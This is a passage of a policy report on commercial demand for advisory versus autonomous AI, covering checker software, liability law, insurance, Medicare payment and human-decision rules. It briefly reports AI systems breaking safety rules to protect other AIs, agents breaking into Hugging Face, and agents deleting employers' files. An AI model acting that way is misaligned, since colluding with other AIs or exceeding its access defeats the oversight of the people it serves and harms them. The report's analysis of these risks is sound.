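Tegmark uses "tool" to mean something people can control, so the term covers driverless cars, which are autonomous agents by the definition used here. This makes the proposal easier to sell, since customers who want a car that drives itself can have one. But it also means that the success of controllable tools wouldn't show that customers want advice. Tegmark relies on regulation, rather than buyers' choices, to keep uncontrollable systems off the market.

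### Who would pay to have agents checked

Scientist AI's most promising customers may be companies that already use agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Before the agent could proceed, Scientist AI would estimate the likely consequences, and another program would block the patch if the estimated risk exceeded a limit set in advance. Nobody would have to read a recommendation, so the check would avoid the low uptake that makes advice to people less valuable. The check would be non-agentic AI but not an advisory tool, because it could stop an action without asking a person.

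In the insurance example, the agent gets 5% of claims wrong. Suppose a checker flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, and a clerk whose time costs $20 per claim settles all the flagged claims. These claims are harder than usual, so the clerk gets 10% of them wrong.

| | An error costs $300 | An error costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $17 | $152 |
| Agent with checker, before paying for the checker | $11.88 | $86.80 |
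| Most the checker is worth per claim | $5.12 | $65.20 |

When errors are expensive, the agent with a checker costs less than even a clerk who always uses advice ($111), unless the checker costs more than about $24 per claim. But if the checker wrongly flagged 16% of correct decisions, it would be worth nothing in the $300 case.

Companies already pay for simpler products of this kind, which screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems. In September 2025, the American networking company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, which makes such software, for $180 million, and the security company Check Point announced it would buy a competitor, Lakera. The deals show that both buyers expect demand, but existing products mostly look for known attacks and forbidden content, so the deals don't show that customers will pay more for a checker with no goals of its own.

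Companies that sell agents can also include a checker in the price. A customer might still want one from another company, because a checker built from the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. *AI Safety* gives another reason, that some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. A bank might reasonably refuse to let one copy of a model approve another copy's payments.

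LawZero's funding is a poor measure of commercial demand. LawZero had US$30 million when it launched and more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). By far the largest commitment came that September, when Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's funding announcement (2026).

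*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The two governments want safer AI and less dependence on foreign technology. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from market pressure, so it can spend years on a design that no customer has asked for.

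If an advisory system succeeds, its best-selling version may be a checker that makes AI agents safer to buy. An insurer that had kept its clerks because errors cost $3,000 each could then give most of their work to an agent and use the checker to flag the claims a person still needs to see.

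## Who pays when advice or an autonomous action causes harm

In the insurance example, we assumed that the insurer pays for every mistake, whether a person or a system makes it. In practice, mistakes often hurt someone else, such as a patient, and the law decides whether that person gets compensation and from whom. The professional or their employer usually pays when the professional acts on advice, but more of the cost can fall on the vendor when a system acts alone, often depending on the vendor's contract.

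### One overdose, three arrangements

Suppose an elderly patient with weak kidneys needs an antibiotic that can damage hearing. Doctors normally give such patients a reduced dose, but this patient gets the full dose and goes partly deaf. It could happen in any of these ways:

- The software recommends the reduced dose, and the doctor ignores it.
- The software misses a recent kidney test and recommends the full dose, and the doctor follows the advice.
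- The software misses the same test and orders the full dose itself, without a doctor's approval.

American malpractice law compares a doctor's actions with the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. Giving the full dose falls below that standard whether the doctor ignored good advice or followed bad advice, so the doctor is probably liable in both cases. The doctor's malpractice insurer would normally pay, and a hospital that employs the doctor may have to pay too.

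*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) cites legal scholars who considered eight scenarios, which varied by whether the AI's advice was right, whether it recommended the usual treatment, and whether the doctor followed it. The scholars expected doctors to face liability in only two scenarios, which match the two overdoses in which a doctor decides.

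Advisory software can strengthen the case against a doctor who ignored it, because it leaves a record of the advice. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. This result supports the Italian physicians' fear that departing from a computer's advice would count against them in court.

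Jurors may be more lenient than scholars expected toward a doctor who follows bad advice. Saenz and colleagues note that simulated jurors often cleared such doctors. But most malpractice cases end before a jury decides them.

The patient could also sue the software's maker. Product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect without proof of carelessness, but American courts have mostly hesitated to apply it to medical software. They have reasoned that such software only makes recommendations and the doctor decides. An advisory vendor therefore gets some protection because a customer's employee makes the final decision.

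That reasoning fails when the software orders the dose itself. The patient could sue the maker over the defect, or the hospital for choosing or supervising the system badly. Each might blame the other, and *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* explains that this can leave victims of complex technology with nobody to hold responsible. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that American courts have not settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor, mainly because few people have brought such cases.

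### The same overdose in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software sold on its own as a product, a point lawyers disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The directive imposes strict liability, so the patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the maker proves otherwise.

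Neither a doctor's mistake nor a contract reduces what the maker owes the patient. If the software missed the kidney test and the doctor failed to notice, the patient can collect the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

| What happened | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
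| Doctor ignores correct advice | Doctor or hospital | Doctor or hospital, under national law |
| Doctor follows wrong advice | Doctor or hospital, rarely the maker | Maker if the software was defective, and the doctor or hospital if careless |
| System acts alone | Unsettled: maker, hospital or both | Maker if the software was defective, and the hospital if careless |

European vendors of advice therefore get much less protection from having a doctor between them and the patient, but they still have two arguments. One is that the product's instructions told doctors to check every dose. Courts must consider those instructions when deciding whether a product is defective, which means it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, and it is easy to foresee that busy doctors won't check everything.

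The other argument is that information is not a product, as the directive's preamble says. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. A court would probably treat an AI adviser differently because it is software, but no court has yet decided how to separate the software from the information it provides.

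The directive gives little protection to businesses that buy agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury or certain damage to property or data that isn't used exclusively for work. If an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a company's customer records, the company's contract with the vendor will usually determine who bears the loss.

A buyer can also legally become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product. If a hospital connects an advisory tool to its ordering system so that recommendations take effect automatically, this could count as a substantial modification, provided that the maker had not foreseen the change and it increases the risk. The hospital might then be strictly liable for a product it bought only for advice. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them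 under the new ones.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue under national laws that require proof of fault, for instance by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while center-right members said Europe already had enough rules.

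### What courts have decided about chatbots and hiring software

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and later argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, even though the chatbot had only given information.

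Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a similar defense. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, so defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, and a hospital and its vendor can still blame each other. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it.

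Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether a vendor can avoid responsibility by describing its product as advice. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and says the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case continue, because Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers had delegated part of the decision to Workday's software. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The judge assumed for these rulings that Mobley's account is true, but they suggest that a court will look at what the software does in practice rather than who formally makes the final decision.

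A system that only talks can also count as a product in the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

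### Vendors that accept liability

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous retinal screening system IDx-DR, assumed liability for the system's performance without waiting for the courts. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) write in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* that the company did so because the system is fully autonomous, and they believe this helps doctors accept it. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company, is also a leading advocate of the general rule that creators are liable for autonomous systems that clinicians use as labeled, while clinicians are liable for decisions they make with assistive AI, which they can evaluate for themselves. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023) summarizes this rule.

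A family doctor who can't read retinal images has a good reason to prefer an autonomous system. An advisory system would be of little benefit because it would leave the doctor to make the final diagnosis and bear the liability for it.

If IDx-DR misses a patient's disease, the patient would normally still have to show that the system was defective or that someone was careless, even though the company has accepted liability. The company's promise mainly protects the doctor from having to pay instead.

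The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organization, has supported this position since 2019. Its policies, reprinted in Gold's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), state that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and "must accept this liability". They add that whoever forces doctors to use a system should be liable if the mandate prevents the doctors from avoiding harm. Abramoff and colleagues write that the AMA's policy now requires vendor liability, but the policy isn't law, and doctors have an interest in having someone else pay. The AMA also wants a doctor to be able to intervene in nearly all medical decisions, which would leave few systems autonomous enough for its rule to apply.

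Utah is testing a similar arrangement for prescriptions. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been able to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), the company is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. If a doctor's name appears on a renewal, the state promises not to discipline that doctor merely for relying on the AI. This protects the doctor's license but does not prevent a malpractice suit.

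Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI, but the pilot has given insurers little experience to learn from. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September.

Most vendors of general-purpose agents make no such promise. They typically cap what they owe a business customer, often at about what the customer paid them over the previous year. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account would probably bear most of the loss if the agent emptied the account. Autonomy makes it possible to shift liability to the vendor, but only if the buyer can find a vendor willing to accept it.

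### Cars that need watching and cars that don't

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes by itself, but Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road and says they are responsible. In Florida in 2019, a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Requiring the driver to supervise reduced Tesla's share of the blame but didn't remove it.

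Mercedes-Benz took the opposite approach with Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away in slow motorway traffic. The company said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused when drivers used it correctly. But in January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was weak and the system was expensive to produce. Drivers could use it only on certain roads and at limited speeds, and freedom from liability apparently did not make up for that.

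Britain has put the same division of responsibility into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat over how an authorized car drives itself, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. An earlier act requires the car's insurer to compensate victims before recovering the money from the manufacturer, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

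### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Businesses normally insure against harming other people, but many of their insurers are now excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through both general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses haven't checked their own.

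These exclusions mostly do not distinguish advice from action. A generative chatbot that gives a customer dangerous instructions falls under Verisk's wording just as an agent does. Advice still has one advantage, because a doctor's malpractice policy generally covers the doctor's own decisions, including those that software influenced, unless the insurer has added an AI exclusion. When an agent acts alone, there may be no insured professional whose decision caused the harm.

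Other policies do not mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Insurers wrote cyber policies around hacking, as Rooprai and Saini (2026) explain in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, so an agent that uses a valid password to delete its own employer's files may not count as a hacker.

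John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by selling cover, so Doyle has a financial interest in this view, but a buyer who can't tell whether a policy will pay has a good reason to put off buying an AI agent.

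Some insurers sell specific cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against a safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. But most companies have no AI-specific insurance, and insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

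### When it matters who is liable

Moving liability from buyer to vendor doesn't necessarily change what anyone buys. In the insurance example, an agent that gets 5% of claims wrong at $3,000 each causes an average of $150 in losses per claim. The buyer pays that $150 either directly or, if the vendor is liable, through a higher price. Either way, the agent costs $152 per claim, compared with $111 for a clerk who always uses advice.

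This assumes that victims collect everything they are owed, which they often don't. A. Russell Localio and colleagues examined New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. If each mistake costs a customer $3,000 but only one customer in ten is compensated, errors cost the insurer an average of $300 each. The agent becomes the cheapest choice at $17, compared with $30 for the well-advised clerk, so the insurer picks the agent even though it harms more people.

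The price also won't include the full cost of harm if the vendor is too small to pay, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986. For example, if a startup has $10 million and its agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the startup can lose only the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. It can charge less than a larger, more careful competitor because it would go bankrupt before paying most of the damage. Leaving some liability with a large buyer, such as a hospital, may be safer in such cases because the buyer will then ask more questions before buying.

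Insurance can solve this problem only if insurers will sell it. They handle accidents well when they happen separately, because many customers' premiums pay for one customer's loss. But one faulty update to a popular agent could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not one mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. An advisory tool can repeat a mistake just as widely, but some users will notice the mistake or ignore the advice.

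Vendors with many customers can make agents more attractive to cautious buyers by taking on their liability. A clinic with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 million claim has an expected cost of $1,000 a year, but it might pay $3,000 to avoid the risk of closing. A vendor with 1,000 such clinics can expect about one claim a year and could cover them all for, say, $1,500 each.

The vendor also usually knows its error rate better than the buyer does. If the insurer in the example suspects that the agent gets 10% of claims wrong, it will expect the agent to cost $302 per claim instead of $152. A vendor that knows the true rate is 5% can offer to pay for the errors and include that cost in its price, which is more convincing than only advertising the lower rate.

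### Proposals that would make autonomy more expensive

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a liability rule for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Their developers and operators would be strictly liable for any harm, and a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Systems that lack at least one of the three properties would qualify for a safe harbor, meaning gentler rules if they met certain conditions.

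The proposal gives developers a reason to leave out autonomy, and it doesn't require a court to judge whether a company trained its model carefully enough, which few judges could do. Narrow systems such as retinal screening and automatic brakes would keep their safe harbor because they are autonomous but not general. A rule that penalized all autonomy could lead to deaths by discouraging automatic braking.

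If a clerk's mistake costs the insurer $300, an agent's mistake would have to cost more than $560 to change the insurer's choice. Strict liability for agents' mistakes could produce such a gap. Suppose each mistake costs the customer $600, and customers must prove carelessness to recover money for a clerk's mistake, which half of them do. A clerk's mistake then costs the insurer $300 on average, while an agent's mistake costs the full $600.

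OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a narrower form of liability. Stanciuc reports that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that Altman raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create something close to a safe harbor for advisory products. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client, as long as the developers publish specified information about how it works. The professional would remain responsible. This would help vendors of advice but might not help sales, because the buyer's staff would carry all the risk and a sensible buyer would pay less.

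A safe harbor could protect the buyer and its staff as well. But when errors cost $300, even complete immunity for advised decisions would not make advice cheaper than the agent, because the clerk's time alone costs more. When errors cost $3,000, the same immunity could let the insurer save money by buying advice that its clerks mostly ignore. Clerks who use the tool only 34% of the time make almost as many mistakes as the agent, yet they would cost the insurer only $20.34 per claim because customers would bear the other $149. Any such safe harbor would need to depend on evidence that people use the advice and that it reduces errors, and victims would need another source of compensation.

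All of these proposals also need a workable distinction between advice and action. A vendor could add an "approve" button to an agent and call it an adviser, which would move liability to an employee who approves hundreds of actions a day and can't properly check any of them. The Workday rulings suggest that judges might reject the adviser label, but only after years of litigation. Strict liability might also favor the largest AI companies, since they can insure themselves and a small competitor can't. If no insurer will cover an agent, strict liability could effectively ban it for companies that can't insure themselves. Some supporters might welcome that for the most dangerous systems, but it would be hard to justify for an agent that books meeting rooms.

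### Has liability changed what people buy?

The best evidence comes from an older technology, electronic medical records. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals became about a third less likely to adopt them after American states made it easier to use electronic records in court, presumably because the records would give patients' lawyers more evidence. An advisory tool that logs every ignored warning creates the same problem for a hospital.

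Liability can also increase demand for technology that prevents harm. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, especially in fields with frequent malpractice claims. One explanation is that doctors who expect to pay less for mistakes have less reason to buy equipment that prevents them. Galasso and Luo later found that patenting of new medical implants dropped sharply when lawsuits made suppliers of the plastics used in implants more fearful of liability. A supplier's liability risk can therefore affect the products that other companies make.

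None of these studies compared advice with autonomous action. Retinal screening and Drive Pilot come closer to such a comparison because their makers accepted liability, which removed one objection to buying an autonomous product. Both still sold slowly, which suggests that liability was not the main obstacle. A new liability rule is more likely to change sales where the agent already works well and saves a lot of labor, and buyers hesitate mainly because they fear paying for its mistakes.

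## Payment, procurement and rules that require a human decision

Payment rules can create a market for advice within a few years, even if the advice helps nobody. The clearest example is computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people 65 and older, began paying more for mammograms read with the software. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

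Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined whether patients benefited from this spending. They compared 625,625 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used the software for about four fifths of them.

| | With software | Without software |
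|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Chance could explain each of these differences. However, the 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Automation bias could explain this, if radiologists looked less carefully at areas the software had not marked. But the software was not assigned at random, and radiologists may have used it more on difficult mammograms, so the lower figure is concerning but does not prove that the software caused harm.

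*Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* cites a conflicting 2008 study of 231,221 mammograms, in which the software helped a single radiologist catch more cancers with only a small increase in the number of women called back. But Lehman's study is a better guide to what Medicare was buying, because its sample was larger and covered many facilities.

Even the software's supporters had to accept that it would give radiologists much more to review. By the most optimistic estimate, it would help them find one more cancer in every 1,000 women, but it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Dismissing 3,000 false marks at five seconds each takes more than four hours.

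Clinics bought the software anyway because insurers paid for its use. Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram and many private insurers paid over $20, which came to more than $400 million a year. If the software costs a clinic $3 per mammogram and takes up $1 of a radiologist's time, a $7 fee gives the clinic a $3 profit on each mammogram, whether or not the software helps find any cancers.

Britain had no such fee, and its National Health Service did not adopt the software for routine screening. The health service normally has two people read each mammogram. In a 2008 trial led by Fiona Gilbert, one reader with the software caught about as many cancers as two readers did. But replacing the second reader would have cost the health service an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Medicare stopped paying a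 separate fee in 2017 and included the software in the price of a mammogram.

### Paying hospitals to switch on warnings

The federal government paid for much more advice through electronic medical records. A 2009 law subsidized hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic records and made "meaningful use" of them. Meaningful use included turning on at least one decision support rule, and later five, along with warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Masud and colleagues put the federal spending at tens of billions of dollars.

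The subsidies increased sales of electronic records. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the program began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose only from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

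But the program required hospitals to keep the warnings on regardless of whether doctors read them or patients benefited. A hospital could qualify even if its doctors dismissed 98.9% of its allergy warnings. It even had a reason to keep bad warnings, since it would have lost the subsidy if it had switched them all off. Medicare dropped the decision support requirement for hospitals in 2017, largely because nearly all of them already met it.

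Holland & Knight (2026) report that hospitals must still be meaningful users of electronic records to get Medicare's full 2.3% payment increase for fiscal 2027. This gives hospitals a strong financial reason to own the software through which most clinical advice reaches doctors, whatever the doctors think of that advice.

### Requiring doctors to consult the software

In 2014 Congress tried to make doctors consult approved software before ordering a CT, MRI or similar outpatient scan for a Medicare patient. The software would compare the order with published criteria. The doctor could ignore the software's advice, but Medicare would not pay for the scan unless the claim recorded a consultation. Doctors who departed from the criteria unusually often would eventually need approval in advance.

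The penalties never took effect. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began with voluntary reporting in July 2018 and moved to a test period without penalties in January 2020, according to its *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. It extended the test repeatedly, then suspended the program and withdrew the regulations effective January 2024, with no date for a restart. It did so mainly because it had found no workable way to verify consultations through payment claims. Doctors had also fought the program. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology, which led a coalition of medical societies against it, calls it "administratively burdensome" in its *AUC Mandate News*.

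The rule also would have penalized the wrong party. The doctor who ordered the scan had to spend time on the software, but if the doctor didn't comply, the radiologist or hospital that performed the scan would have lost the payment.

A randomized trial suggests that the benefits would have been small. In *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019) gave the software to half of 3,511 doctors and other clinicians at a large Wisconsin health system. For a year, these clinicians saw a warning whenever they ordered a scan that scored poorly and had a better alternative. They ordered 6% fewer such scans than the other half, or about one fewer per clinician, but each still ordered about 15 despite the warnings. The total number of expensive scans did not fall detectably.

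Some of the improvement may also have come from changes in the stated reasons for scans rather than in the scans ordered. Changing the reason for a head scan from "headache" to "thunderclap headache" raised the scan's score from 3 to 9 out of 9, which made the warning disappear. Earlier studies that compared hospitals before and after they installed such software found that scans that were probably inappropriate fell by 50% to 80%. The much smaller effect in a randomized trial is a good reason to distrust before-and-after figures from vendors.

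A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would bring back a revised version of the requirement, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports projected savings of about $2 billion for Medicare and $1.5 billion for patients over ten years. These savings are hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin trial unless penalties work much better than warnings. The American College of Radiology, which supports the bill, also wrote most of the criteria in the software that Doyle and colleagues tested.

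### Advice that doctors can check for themselves

American device law helps sellers of advice in a different way, by letting some of them skip FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
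2. It works from medical information such as a patient's record, test results or published studies.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't replace the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA became more lenient about the third condition. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a regulated device. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software can therefore recommend a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays.

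The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions, because a doctor facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its answer. The FDA exempts some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, for example, but still regulates software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

Software that ordered the antibiotic itself would not qualify for the exemption from FDA review, because it would replace the doctor's judgment. A vendor can therefore save the time and cost of review by building an adviser that explains its reasoning instead of an agent for the same task. This is where American law comes closest to rewarding the kind of advice that safety researchers want.

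But the exemption depends on how the vendor intends doctors to use the software, so the vendor keeps it even if a busy doctor accepts every recommendation unread. The exemption also doesn't cover advisory tools that read images, such as mammography software, or those that advise patients directly. The FDA's new leniency is a choice about enforcement, and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can reverse it. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

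### What the billing codes pay for

A vendor also needs a way for customers to get paid. American doctors bill for most services with codes that the American Medical Association maintains. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which the association's coding panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into three categories and divides the third into three levels.

| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does |
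|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Presents relevant data without a score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | Produces a new measure, such as a risk score | Uses the measure in deciding on care |
| Autonomous, level I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Autonomous, level II | Prepares to act on its own conclusion | Has a reasonable chance to stop it first |
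| Autonomous, level III | Starts treatment by itself | Oversees the results and can intervene |

"Autonomous" here means that the software reaches a conclusion without a doctor's help. Level I software still leaves every action to the doctor, so this report counts it as an advisory tool. Sales of "autonomous" medical AI are therefore poor evidence of demand for agents unless the seller specifies the level.

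The categories affect who gets paid, though they do not set prices. Retinal photographs have separate codes for a doctor's reading and for analysis by autonomous software, and Medicare's price includes payment for the doctor's work only under the first. An eye specialist who lets the software read the photographs gives up that payment, while a family clinic with no specialist gains a fee it could not otherwise earn. Payment thus favors autonomy in clinics that lack a specialist and discourages it where a specialist helps decide what to buy.

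Some medical billing codes describe services that include a person's work. AAPC, an organization for medical billing staff, lists a new code for software that estimates heart risk from the fat around a patient's arteries. The code includes an interpretation and report by a physician or other qualified professional. A hospital that removed that person to save money would no longer be providing the service the code describes.

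Medicare is still working out how to price software. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* reports that in July 2026 Medicare proposed a new category for programs that analyze patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation, its first attempt at a standard payment structure for them. For 21 of the 36 billing codes in the proposal, Medicare would choose payment groups that roughly preserved the 2026 rates, which Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls a "structured holding pen". This avoids disruption, but it doesn't direct more money to the software that helps patients most.

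Medicare's extra payments for new technology in hospitals are better designed. BriefCase-Triage checks CT scans and alerts doctors to urgent findings. For fiscal 2027, Medicare will pay hospitals up to $137.53 per case for using it, which is 65% of its average cost, according to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. The hospital still has to pay at least $74 for an average case, so it has a reason to ask whether the alerts are worth having, whereas clinics that bought mammography software could make a profit without considering whether it was useful.

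Medicare is also closing a shortcut to these payments. The California Hospital Association's *Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026) explains that some technologies with a special FDA designation could qualify just by being expensive. Without the shortcut, a new product must also show that it substantially improves care. This should make it harder for a vendor to repeat the success of mammography software, though it will delay payment for some products that work.

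### Where the law requires a person

Governments can also protect human decisions directly. The rules differ in how much work they require from the person.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People with suitable training and authority must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Starts December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
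| EU data protection law, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions | In force since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows most such decisions if people can contest them and get human intervention, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Main provisions in force since February 2026 |
| US federal memorandum on AI use | Agencies must test and monitor "high-impact" AI and provide human oversight and appeals | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |
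| California health insurance law | Only a qualified clinician can deny care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Texas health insurance law | An automated system can't make such a denial, even in part | In force since September 2025 |
| Arizona health insurance law | A medical director must personally review each such denial | In force since July 2026 |
| Illinois therapy law | AI can't make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients | In force since August 2025 |
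| Nevada mental health law | Companies can't offer AI as a provider of mental health care | In force since July 2025 |

The AI Act generally requires the person overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and be able to stop it, but not to approve each decision. An agent with a trained supervisor can therefore comply. However, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect sales.

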